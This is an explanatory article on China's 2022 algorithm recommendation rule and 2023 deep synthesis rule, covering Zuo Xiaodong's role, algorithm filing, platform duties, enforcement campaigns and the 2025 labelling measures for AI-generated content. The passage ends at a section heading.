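# Zuo Xiaodong and China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

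## Zuo Xiaodong and the two rules

Zuo Xiaodong (左晓栋) is a Chinese specialist in cybersecurity policy who has helped draft regulations in that field and explains them in the press. The two rules regulate algorithms in online services, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, was the lead author of both. The Provisions on algorithmic recommendation in internet information services (the algorithm recommendation rule) took effect on 1 March 2022 and apply to services that use algorithms to select, rank or produce what users see. The Provisions on deep synthesis in internet information services (the deep synthesis rule) took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to make or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Interim measures on generative AI services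 came into force seven months after the deep synthesis rule, and some accounts treat the two earlier rules as groundwork for them.

No commentary by Zuo on either rule has been found, though some may exist, since Zuo has written for the CAC's magazine. Without it, no opinion about recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis can fairly be attributed to Zuo, and any interpretation of the two rules has to rely on their texts and on other commentators.

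### Zuo's career and public comments

The firmest evidence about Zuo's career dates from July 2021, when Chinese regulators opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after its shares began trading in the United States. In the China Daily report *Internet platforms targeted in data security reviews*, Ma (2021) identified Zuo as vice-president of the China Information Security Research Institute and as someone who "once helped draft cybersecurity regulations". The state-run newspaper Global Times gave the same post that month, but the vice-presidency is certain only for that summer. Momentum Works, a firm that covers Asia's digital economy, published an English summary of an interview about Didi that Zuo gave to the newspaper Southern Weekly. The summary called Zuo's employer the "China Academy of Information Security", evidently another translation of the same Chinese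 name, and said Zuo had helped research and draft many major cybersecurity policies. Zuo's drafting role is therefore well attested, but none of the three sources named a particular regulation.

Three years later Zuo was writing about data exports. Trivium China's *CAC's supreme data security confidence* (2024), a notice from a service that tracks Chinese technology policy, called Zuo "one of the key architects of China's cross-border data security framework". It reported that Zuo had co-written an article for the CAC's magazine, arguing that China's system for securing cross-border data flows works and is superior. The magazine is probably *China Cyberspace Affairs*, since Geopolitechs' *China's head of top data security regulator* calls it the agency's only official journal. Data export is a related but separate subject. Its rules decide which data may leave the country and on what terms,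 whereas the two algorithm rules cover what online services show people. Zuo's work on data exports therefore doesn't show what Zuo thinks of the algorithm rules.

The Southern Weekly interview best shows how Zuo comments on a regulation. Some people had guessed that regulators were reviewing Didi as an operator of critical information infrastructure, the legal category for networks and systems on which the country depends. Zuo called this view neither informed nor comprehensive. He cited the text of the Cybersecurity Review Measures, which let any of twelve government bodies start a review if it believes that a product or service endangers national security. He also said that a review could begin before a company went public. The measures had run as a trial for three years from June 2017, and a few smaller companies had been through a review before Didi. A review normally took 45 working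 days, with 15 more for a complicated case, and domestic and foreign firms received equal treatment.

This is a useful guide to how the procedure works, from someone who knew it well. It also takes the regulator's side throughout. The summary by Momentum Works contains no criticism of the review, and Zuo took the same tone in telling Global Times that government departments now had a clear plan for carrying it out.

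### Expert interpretations

When the CAC issues a rule, it commonly publishes short commentaries of this sort alongside it under the heading "expert interpretation" (专家解读), and other government websites reprint them. One example, on a county government's website, is Jiang Yan's *健全数据安全法律制度 筑牢网络数据安全防线*, which explained the regulation on network data security that the State Council, China's cabinet, had just issued. Jiang began by praising the regulation, saying that it further improved China's data security law, that it was of great significance for the digital economy, and that its drafters had worked scientifically and openly. Jiang then quoted Xi Jinping as saying that without cybersecurity there is no national security.

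Jiang's article also includes some useful legal analysis. It places the regulation under three existing statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and identifies where the regulation adds detail to them: how a company must notify people and obtain consent, how it must assess risks to important data, when data may cross the border, and what duties a platform has when third parties operate on it.

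The algorithm recommendation rule received similar treatment. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has an English version of one such text, *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, in its library of translated Chinese documents. CSIS describes the original as a CAC publication explaining the legal principles behind the rule.

An article of this kind is good evidence of how the regulator wants people to understand a rule, including which harms it had in mind, which statute it believes it is carrying out, and sometimes what a vague term means. The evidence is stronger if the writer helped draft the rule. It is poor evidence that the rule is wise or that anyone enforces it, because the regulator chooses what to publish beside its own rule and would be unlikely to include a hostile reading. An expert interpretation by Zuo would need to be read the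 same way, and Zuo's drafting experience would not by itself make it an independent judgement.

Chinese writers discuss the practical difficulties. In *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, Xiong welcomed the rule on recommendation algorithms as a world first and then, according to the CSIS summary, discussed the pitfalls of putting it into practice. Readers therefore can't reliably judge how much doubt a commentary contains from its headline.

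### Dates and issuers

Accounts of the two rules often give different dates for the same event, mainly because such Chinese regulations pass through several stages. The CAC publishes a draft for comment, adopts a final text at an internal meeting, gets the agreement of the other ministries, and issues a signed order, which it may post online days or weeks later.

| | Algorithm recommendation rule | Deep synthesis rule |
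|---|---|---|
| Draft for comment | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| Adoption by the CAC | 16 November 2021 | 3 November 2022 |
| Date on the order | 31 December 2021 (No. 9) | 25 November 2022 (No. 12) |
| Publication online | 4 January 2022 | 11 December 2022 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Issuing agencies | CAC, the industry and public security ministries, and the State Administration for Market Regulation | CAC and the same two ministries |

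The dates of adoption, signature and effect come from the official Chinese texts, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2022) for the first rule and *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) for the second. The publication dates come from the regulator's web pages, available in English as *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) and *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022). China Briefing's *China to Regulate Deep Synthesis (Deepfake) Technology Starting 2023* states that the agencies issued the second rule on 25 November, which is the date of signature, while a law firm's overview, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), gives the date of publication, 11 December.

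The CAC released the draft deep synthesis rule 24 days after it published the final algorithm recommendation rule, and a month before that rule took effect. The drafters therefore had no experience of the first rule in operation when they wrote the first public version of the second, and the two look more like parallel projects than a first attempt and a revision. The drafters had longer to revise the deep synthesis rule, which was adopted nine months after its draft, compared with less than three months for the algorithm recommendation rule. Companies then had 30 days between its publication and its entry into force, compared with eight weeks for the earlier rule.

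On the day the draft of the first rule was released, DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, called it pioneering and published reactions from three foreign specialists, including Toner (2021), in *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations*. The draft put the CAC alone in charge of administering the rule, but the final version added other authorities. This is the first change listed with the English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles competition and consumer protection, signed the first rule but not the second. A likely reason is that recommendation algorithms also affect prices and sales, which the agency oversees.

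### The scope of the algorithm recommendation rule

Under Article 2, the rule applies to anyone who uses "algorithm recommendation technology" to provide internet information services within the People's Republic of China. The definition of that technology is a good deal wider than the everyday sense of "recommendation". It means providing information to users by means of five types of algorithm:

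- generation and synthesis (生成合成类), where the algorithm makes the content, for instance an artificial voice or picture;
- personalised push (个性化推送类), as in a video feed that depends on what the user watched before;
- ranking and selection (排序精选类), as in a list of trending topics;
- search and filtering (检索过滤类), as in a search engine's results;
- dispatch and decision-making (调度决策类), as when a platform assigns drivers to passengers or orders to couriers.

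The examples are illustrations and do not appear in the article. The list is open, since it ends with 等, which here means "and the like", so two lawyers, Li (李) and Qiao (乔), treat the five as typical forms. In *论“算法推荐”视阈下的互联网平台注意义务*, they came to the definition from copyright law, where recommendation algorithms had already reached the courts. On 21 December 2021, ten days before the date on the CAC's order, a court gave judgment in a suit by the video site iQiyi against the news app Toutiao over the television drama *Story of Yanxi Palace*. The case had become known as the first on algorithm recommendation, and Li and Qiao regard it as the start of an effort to raise the duty of care that platforms owe to copyright holders. They see the CAC's rule as a legislative response to the same problem.

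In all five types, an algorithm determines the information a user receives, whether or not that information already existed. A feed that selects an uploaded video and a voice generator that produces a new recording both meet the definition. This explains why a rule on recommendation lists generation and synthesis first, even though that type involves no recommending in the ordinary sense.

Article 2 classifies algorithms by function. A legal commentary in the CSIS library argues that the law should instead classify them by the type and severity of the harm they do, and supervise each class differently. That approach would separate a trending list that distorts public debate from one that ranks recipes, while Article 2 puts both in the same class. Other parts of the rule therefore have to separate risky services from harmless ones. For example, the duty to file algorithms with the CAC depends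 on a service's influence on public opinion.

### The scope of the deep synthesis rule

The second rule covers the first of the five types. Duan, Xu and Wang, three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, examined its draft for companies that make "virtual digital humans", computer-generated figures whose faces may derive from those of real people. Their article, *虚拟数字人系列之六* (段, 徐 and 王, 2022), quotes the draft's definition of deep synthesis as technology that uses generation-and-synthesis algorithms, chiefly deep learning and virtual reality, to produce text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information. The draft also named six kinds of technique, again in a non-exhaustive list. Its term for the algorithms (生成合成类) is the first item in the algorithm recommendation rule's list, so both rules apply to a company that offers the public a face-swapping app.

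English-language summaries often translate "deep synthesis" as "deepfake", as China Briefing does in its title. That word is too narrow because it suggests a forged video of a real person. The legal term also covers written text, imaginary scenery, a shop's virtual sales assistant and a fraudster's cloned voice.

China had begun regulating synthetic media before these two rules. 段 and colleagues point out that two other sets of provisions, one on the "ecosystem" of online content and one on online audio and video services, already contained general clauses on it, and that regulators had been working out an approach for some time. The lawyers saw precision as the draft's contribution, because it clarified the situations in which companies use the technology and set information security duties for both providers and users. A subheading in Creemers's translation of the draft (2022), in *Translation*,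 reduces those duties to labels and content controls.

The final deep synthesis rule has 25 articles in five chapters. Article 3 makes the CAC responsible for coordinating supervision across the country, while the telecommunications authorities and the police act within their own remits. The opening article shares several aims with that of the earlier algorithm recommendation rule, including promoting "core socialist values", safeguarding national security and protecting the lawful rights of citizens, and it cites the same four pieces of higher legislation. It omits one aim listed in the earlier rule, the healthy and orderly development of internet information services. Both rules give way wherever a statute or a State Council regulation provides otherwise, but this clause gives neither rule priority over the other, so a synthetic-media service that meets both definitions has to comply with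 both.

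## The algorithm filing system and the duties of recommendation platforms

Algorithm filing (算法备案) requires certain providers to submit details of their algorithms and a self-assessment to the CAC, which publishes part of what they submit. The algorithm recommendation rule also imposes duties towards users, workers and consumers, whether or not a service has to file.

### How a short-video app files

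Article 24 covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", in the translation by Toner and colleagues. The rule defines neither term, so companies borrow a definition from a 2018 regulation on security assessments. Liu Tianlong (2025), a graduate student in AI law, quotes it in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a study of the filing duty. The definition covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and several other formats, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao advise companies to read the test broadly, since almost any service that supplies information to the public might meet it.

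Suppose a company launches a short-video app whose feed picks each clip based on what the user has watched. The definition names short video, so the company must file within ten working days of starting the service. It files through an online system that opened on the day the rule took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). Article 24 requires the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm (here personalised push, one of the rule's five types), a self-assessment report and the text the company proposes to make public.

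The online form requires more information than the article lists. Sheehan and Du (2022) examined the system's user manual in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Screenshots in the manual show that a company must name every dataset it used to train the model, whether open-source or its own, and give the source of each. It must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload the self-assessment as a PDF.

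The national or provincial cyberspace office then has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it accepts the filing, issues a number and publishes the entry. If not, it refuses the filing and explains why. The company must display the number prominently in the app, with a link to the published entry.

A company has 10 working days to amend its filing when the filed information changes, and 20 working days to cancel the filing if it closes the app. Because the amendment deadline runs from a change in the filed information rather than in the algorithm itself, the company can presumably retrain its feed every night without filing again, as long as the description and list of datasets remain accurate.

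If a company fails to file, the authorities first issue a warning or a public reprimand and order it to comply. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $14,000 at most). If a company used false materials to obtain its filing, they revoke the filing and, in serious cases, impose the same suspension and fine. The fine is trivial for a large platform, but a video app would lose far more from being unable to add new videos.

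### Licences, security assessments and source code

A company must obtain a licence before it starts the activity the licence permits. For example, Article 13 of China's rules on recommendation algorithms requires a recommendation service that carries news to hold a news permit. A short-video app, by contrast, may open first and file afterwards, and under Article 25 officials may refuse the filing only if the materials are incomplete.

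Article 27 separately requires the same class of providers to carry out a security assessment under other state regulations. This assessment is easy to confuse with the self-assessment report in the filing. Under Article 28, the authorities can also assess an algorithm themselves and set a deadline for correcting any problems they find.

Sheehan and Du found no sign that filing gives the government access to companies' algorithms or their code, and they cite further reporting to the same effect. The list in Article 24 supports this, since it requires a company to describe its algorithm but not to hand it over. There was some confusion about this at first. In 2022 the technology blog Interconnected wrote that a major regulator had gained access to the algorithms behind the products it oversees, apparently for the first time anywhere, and that the CAC now effectively had TikTok's algorithm,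 because TikTok's owner, ByteDance, shares its algorithms between TikTok and the Chinese app Douyin. An inspection might give the government more access than filing does, because Article 28 obliges providers to keep network records and give inspectors the technical and data support they need, though it doesn't mention source code.

### Duties towards users, workers and consumers

The main duties outside the filing system are these:

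| Article | What the platform must do | Penalty in the rule itself |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Regularly review its algorithms, models, data and results; avoid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending | Warning; in serious cases suspension of updates and a fine |
| 17 | Offer recommendations that ignore personal characteristics, or an easy way to switch recommendations off; let users choose or delete the tags that describe them | Same |
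| 18 | Offer versions suited to minors; keep content that could lead them to copy dangerous acts out of their feeds; avoid drawing them into addiction | None; other laws apply |
| 19 | Adapt services to older people's needs, such as travel and medical care; detect fraud | None; other laws apply |
| 20 | Protect workers' pay, rest and holidays when algorithms assign orders, set pay and measure working time | None; other laws apply |
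| 21 | Refrain from unreasonable differences in price or terms based on a consumer's habits or preferences | None; other laws apply |

Under Article 32, the authorities apply whatever penalties other legislation provides for breaches of the duties to minors, older people, workers and consumers. The practical strength of these protections therefore depends on labour, consumer and child-protection law.

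The working conditions of delivery riders had become a public concern before the rule existed. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how algorithms at the delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me kept shortening delivery times until riders ran red lights and drove against traffic to keep up. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, trace the rule's worker protections partly to these riders. Between the draft and the final text, the drafters added the article on older people and removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", according to the change list published with the translation by Toner and colleagues.

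Article 17 attracted the most attention, and Xiong tested it in the week the rule took effect. Taobao, a shopping app, and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, both let users turn recommendations off, but Xiong, who works in information technology and was deliberately looking, needed some time to find the setting in the big apps. With recommendations off, Zhihu's main page showed Xiong no more than three new items a day, repeated old answers and never drew on the site's own list of popular posts. Xiong suspected Zhihu of making the alternative dull on purpose, but this was one user's rough count, and Zhihu may just not have built a decent feed that works without personal data. Article 17 gives people a right to turn recommendations off but sets no standard for what they get instead. Xiong proposed that platforms ask for express permission before they personalise anything, on the model of European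 data protection law.

### What regulators learn from filings

The CAC published the first batch of 30 filed algorithms in August 2022. It included products from Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, Meituan and Weibo, and some unexpected ones, such as an app for sharing baby pictures with relatives. The blog Interconnected noted that Didi was missing, even though its business is dispatching cars, as were the shopping sites JD.com and Pinduoduo, the video site Bilibili, and Zhihu. Kuaishou, a short-video app, had filed both its feed and its visual effects, the latter under generation and synthesis, while Douyin, which offers similar effects, had filed only its feed. The blog read these differences as signs of each company's attitude to the regulator. A more mundane explanation is that this was a first batch, and the CAC had said it would add to it. Under either explanation, the list was not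 a reliable guide to which algorithms were influential in China.

The published entries contained very little, usually six short answers on a single page. In its entry for trending searches, Weibo explained that the algorithm adds search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed this. Liu blames the rule, which lets companies decide what to publish and sets no minimum. Companies also have a good reason to disclose little, since they treat their algorithms as trade secrets.

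The unpublished part of a filing is more informative. A list of training datasets is a substantive disclosure, but outsiders cannot tell whether the self-assessment is cursory or thorough. It is also unclear how much officials could do with a thorough one. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain their technology to the CAC. They defend the registry in modest terms, arguing that officials previously did not know what information they lacked and can use even a skeletal record to see where to ask for more.

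Later events partly support Sheehan and Du's expectation that regulators would demand more from platforms. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that in August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator ordered platforms under its supervision to publish the basic rationale, purposes and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. The first group was Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and Didi. But Article 16 had required platforms to publicise the same information since March 2022, and five of the six companies had been on the first list. Three years of filing had evidently not produced explanations that satisfied the regulator.

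### Notification or approval

Liu identifies four views among Chinese legal scholars about what kind of official act a filing is. Some call it a licence in substance, because an unfiled product is not allowed on the market. Others call it a confirmation, by which the state vouches for the algorithm and users can rely on that assurance. A third view is that filing merely notifies the government, so the company still bears the risk and is liable for any harm. Liu prefers the fourth view, that filing is a "factual act" in which officials collect and archive information without changing anyone's rights or duties.

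Liu argues persuasively against the first two views. Officials check the form of the documents, not the quality of the algorithm, so they cannot vouch for it, and the ten-day period after launch fits badly with the idea of a licence. Liu's own proposals are harder to reconcile with this argument. Liu rejects the licence theory because it would put a barrier in front of new technology, but then recommends strict examination and firm approval in advance, which would turn filing into a licence. Liu cites Articles 24 and 25 in support, but those articles allow a service to run before it files.

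Another Chinese article on the filing of generative AI algorithms, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, also finds too little official scrutiny and argues that the authorities do not adequately perform their filing duties. It proposes that they commit to receiving materials and checking that they meet procedural requirements, tell companies clearly what is missing, and then use random inspections and credit ratings. This plan is more coherent than Liu's because it keeps filing as a notification and leaves the scrutiny until afterwards.

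Practitioners describe much the same thing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews from April to June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. Its sources described ordinary algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality. According to the article, scholars disagree about how filing works for generative AI, for which the authorities have added a much stricter large-model filing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observations that many AI firms merely have to register, while Matt Sheehan, the co-author of the Carnegie study, argues that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied and so ran something close to a licensing regime. For a recommendation feed, the text of the rule and the lawyers' experience both indicate a notification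 with a check for completeness. However, the interviews were few, and Bit Wise warns that sources contradicted one another and that procedures kept changing.

### Whether anyone can verify an audit

Article 8 requires platforms to review their algorithms regularly, but in 2022 Xiong doubted that regulators could tell whether platforms were doing so. When a platform has to screen out illegal content, a single banned post shows that the screening failed. A recommendation algorithm's effects, however, show only statistically, over a long period and across many users, so a company could review its algorithm only as a formality without leaving obvious evidence.

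The type of algorithm also matters. In a linear regression, a simple predictive model, each piece of information about a user has a weight that an auditor can read directly. A deep neural network transforms that information through many layers, and the intermediate values often have no real-world meaning. Xiong cites Google, which could not find out why its photo service labelled black people as gorillas and eventually deleted the label. Xiong hoped that the rule would push companies towards algorithms they could explain, but it does not require them to give up those they cannot.

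The objection is sound, but it applies to some duties more than others. An inspector can test for price discrimination by comparing what two accounts pay for the same hotel room, and can measure delivery deadlines from the records that Article 28 requires platforms to keep. A regulator can measure statistical effects when it has the data and knows what to count. "Information cocoons", the narrowing of what people see to what they already like, are the hardest to measure because the rule sets no threshold for when a feed is too narrow.

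Regulators have since tried to make the duty more concrete, mainly with checklists. *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, by Cai Ming, also of Guantao, describes a checklist from late 2024 that covers cocoons and addiction under headings such as how users select interests, how the platform manages their tags and how well its anti-addiction measures work. Most of the checklist concerns features and procedures, which an inspector can see, but the last heading concerns results, so Xiong's problem applies there too. The Internet Society of China's *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), an industry-association standard for managing recommendation algorithms, took effect on 24 December 2025.

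### Enforcement since 2024

The checklist came with a campaign that the four agencies behind the algorithm recommendation rule ordered on 12 November 2024. Cai lists the five problems it targeted: repetitive recommendations that create cocoons, manipulation of trending lists, harm to gig workers, price discrimination against existing customers, and a lack of services that use algorithms for good. The rule already had provisions on most of these. Companies had until the end of the year to inspect themselves, and officials would evaluate the results in January, as Fortune (2024) reported. The campaign ended on 14 February 2025.

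The CAC's own assessment in May 2025 was lukewarm. Douyin, the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu, Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had adjusted their algorithms or related features. But an official quoted in Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* admitted that some features were ineffective, much recommended content was low quality and feeds still fell short of public expectations. Xiong had made a similar complaint about the off switch three years earlier.

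In September 2025 the CAC penalised several platforms over their trending lists. The news app Toutiao faced a summons, an order to correct the problem, a warning and action against the staff responsible, according to Dawn's *China penalises ByteDance and Alibaba platforms in content crackdown*. China Daily (2025) identifies the legal basis as the regulations on the online content "ecosystem", in force since March 2020, although the algorithm recommendation rule also regulates trending lists. The cases are therefore weak evidence that the newer rule has added much to the regulator's powers over content.

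In 2026 the emphasis moved to prices and working conditions. In January the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices for food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, travel and ticketing platforms. The same month, it and the market regulator issued measures against discriminatory pricing by online trading platforms (Cheng, *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds*, 2026). In early February the CAC pressed representatives of 19 platforms to deal with the problems on the list, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026).

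By May, 14 platforms had carried out 63 changes and made 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) describes the measures. Several platforms promised not to assign orders according to a worker's gender, age or past acceptance of orders. Delivery platforms made their time windows more flexible and largely stopped fining riders for lateness. Platforms also promised not to charge people different prices under identical conditions because of their browsing history or spending power. These commitments are much more specific than Articles 20 and 21, and outsiders could check several of them. The CAC conceded that some platforms had corrected problems selectively or would not act until their competitors did. It promised special inspections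 where necessary and penalties for serious violations, but Xinhua's report mentions no penalties imposed so far.

Delivery riders and drivers gained stronger protection in 2026, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued labour rules for gig workers. The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* explains that platforms must negotiate maximum working hours with unions or worker representatives, and that the app must stop sending orders to anyone who reaches the limit. Unions can also demand negotiations over the algorithms that set pay and assign work, and the company must supply the information they need. This goes well beyond filing because workers can directly question the algorithms that manage them. The target for broad compliance is 2027, but the published text does not specify in much detail how the rules will be enforced.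 Eight ministries issued guidance on riders' pay and safety in 2021, but delivery times kept shrinking.

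## Labelling synthetic content and the duties of deep synthesis services

The deep synthesis rule requires services that make synthetic content to label it. Measures in force since September 2025 specify how to do so and set detailed duties for the platforms that distribute it.

### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

Article 23 of the official Chinese text defines deep synthesis broadly, as six groups of techniques for generating or editing content: text; speech; other sound, such as music; faces and other biometric features in pictures and video; non-biometric features in pictures and video; and digital people and virtual scenes. Face swapping, the original deepfake, is one technique in one of these groups. Image enhancement and repair also count, so the rule covers an online service that uses deep learning to sharpen old family photographs, even though people would not usually call the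 results deepfakes.

Chinese regulators began with the narrower problem of deepfakes. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) begins its account in February 2019, when an internet user called "Face Change Bro" put the actress Yang Mi's face over another actress's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and two months later a legislative subcommittee announced a ban on using such techniques to infringe people's likeness rights. That August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. In November the CAC and two other bodies issued rules on online audio and video, which required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information" made with deep learning. Sheehan thinks these rules were probably a hasty response to the outcry over Zao, and finds their labelling requirements vague.

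The term "deep synthesis" came from industry. Tencent Research Institute, the policy think tank of the company behind WeChat, argued in a May 2020 report that "deepfake" was an "amateur and unscientific" name for all AI-generated content and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used the phrase before. The Communist Party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for legislation in December 2020, but the CAC's January 2022 draft used Tencent's term.

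In the summary of the study, Sheehan concludes that technology companies successfully nudged regulators towards the milder word, but the detailed account is more cautious. How the term entered the drafting "remains a mystery", and regulators may have picked it up from policy debate. The dates make Tencent's influence on the vocabulary likely, but they don't show that anyone lobbied for it. The change may also have worked against Tencent, because its report described many useful applications to make the technology look respectable, and the CAC then wrote a rule broad enough to cover them. Sheehan allows that the regulators might have done so anyway.

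### Providers, technical supporters and users

The rule divides responsibility among three parties. A service provider, such as the company behind a face-swapping app, offers deep synthesis services. A technical supporter supplies the technology, for instance by licensing a face-swapping model to that company. A user makes, copies, publishes or spreads content with the service. All three definitions include individuals, so a hobbyist who runs a public voice-cloning website is a provider.

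Providers have the most duties. They must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, using, for example, a phone number, an identity card or the state's online identity service. They must screen users' inputs and the service's outputs, by software or by hand, and report illegal or harmful material to the authorities. When people use a service to spread false information, the provider must also act to correct it. Providers must offer a convenient channel for appeals and complaints and publish a time limit for replies.

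Providers and technical supporters share the technical duties. Both must keep training data secure, follow personal information law when that data includes personal information, and regularly review their algorithms. If they offer tools that edit faces or voices, or that generate objects and scenes which might affect national security or the "national image", they must carry out a security assessment or commission one. Both may also have to file their algorithms. Only providers have to label content, presumably because a company that supplies a model doesn't control how the finished app presents its output.

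Users may not make prohibited content or fake news. Article 22 refers to other legislation for the penalties on providers and supporters that break the rules, and sets no fines of its own.

### Articles 16 to 18

Article 16 requires providers to add a technical label to everything that users generate or edit with their service. The label must not interfere with use, and providers must also keep logs as other laws require. The Chinese text requires both labelling and logging, but Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an unofficial English translation, joins the two duties with "or", which would let a provider keep logs instead of labelling. Article 16 mentions only "technical measures" and does not specify what form the label must take, though Sheehan describes it as a digital watermark, a signal hidden in the picture or sound.

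Article 17 requires a visible label where content could confuse or mislead the public. It applies to five kinds of service:

- text that simulates a human writer or speaker, as in chatbots;
- synthetic or imitated voices, and edits that significantly change a speaker's identity;
- generated, swapped or manipulated faces and bodies;
- immersive, realistic scenes;
- any other service that generates content or significantly alters it.

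The last item is broad enough to cover most services, so in practice whether a provider must add a visible label usually depends on whether the public could be misled. Providers of other deep synthesis services must offer a visible label and tell users that they can apply it. Article 18 forbids anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or hide either type of label.

Article 9 of the algorithm recommendation rule had already required platforms that found unlabelled synthetic content to label it prominently before distributing it further. Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, calls that rule the first to require labels at the dissemination stage, in an article published in translation by Geopolitechs as *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Labelling itself was older, since the 2019 rules had required it for audio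 and video.

### The labelling measures of 2025

Neither rule specified what a label should look like or what information it should hold. On 7 March 2025 the CAC, the industry and public security ministries and the National Radio and Television Administration issued measures that did, along with a mandatory national standard. Both took effect on 1 September. Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that technology companies and social media platforms had to start marking AI-made material clearly from that date.

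The full text appears in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. A video must carry a visible label in its opening frame and near the playback area. Text needs a notice or symbol at the start, the end or a suitable point in between, or a label beside it on the screen. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm "short-long, short-short", which Yu explains is Morse code for "AI".

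The technical label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored in its header. It must mark the content as synthetic, identify the service that made it and give a content number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. The CAC says this is because watermarks in media files, and hidden labels inside text, are still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Yu adds that many small and medium-sized sites couldn't manage watermarking.

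It is less clear whether synthetic content that is unlikely to confuse the public is still exempt from the visible label. Article 4 of the measures applies to services covered by the first paragraph of Article 17, which keeps the test of public confusion. In one published answer to reporters, the CAC repeats that test and says that Article 4 builds on it, but in another it describes the duty to add visible labels to synthetic content without repeating the test. Given this uncertainty, a cautious company would label all synthetic content.

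Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata of what users upload and add a label of their own, worded according to what they find:

| What the platform finds | What its label tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as synthetic | The content is synthetic |
| No such metadata, but a declaration by the user | The content may be synthetic |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected to be synthetic |

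In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code to the metadata. Yu explains that, to save costs, the metadata has to identify only the last platform that distributed the file. An investigator can therefore see which service made a video and which platform last distributed it, but not necessarily the platforms in between.

App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content and, if it does, check its labelling materials. The deep synthesis rule already required them to check security assessments and filings. The measures also extend the ban on tampering to cover forging labels and providing tools that help others tamper. However, they prohibit only "malicious" acts, a condition that Article 18 does not include.

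### A face-swapped video

Suppose someone uses an app to put a colleague's face on a dancer and wants to post the video on a short-video platform. The app must remind the user to tell the colleague and get separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use. It doesn't have to require proof, so a user can ignore the reminder. The app then screens the material, adds both labels to the finished video and keeps its logs.

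The user may ask for a copy without the visible label. The app can supply one if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, but it must record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months. This exception covers only the visible label, so the metadata should remain. Before posting the video, the user must declare that it is synthetic and apply the platform's label.

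If the user declares nothing and the metadata is intact, the platform must label the video as synthetic. If the user has also removed the metadata, perhaps by recording the screen, the platform must add a "suspected" label when it detects signs that the video is synthetic. If it detects none, the video appears unlabelled, and the platform has not clearly broken the rules because, as Yu confirms, the measures don't oblige platforms to detect synthetic content.

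Since 14 June 2026, short-video platforms have refused to publish AI-made videos without a proper label, applying more detailed requirements from the CAC. Zhang Xiaowen (2026), a commentator for the state news site China.org.cn, describes the requirements in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*. The words "AI generated" must appear within the first three seconds and take up at least 5% of the width of the picture. People who hide a video's origin risk having it removed or its circulation reduced, or losing their account. Zhang presents this as a move from punishing violations afterwards to blocking them in advance. That is true of videos the platform recognises as synthetic, but it still has to detect undeclared ones first.

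### Compliance and enforcement

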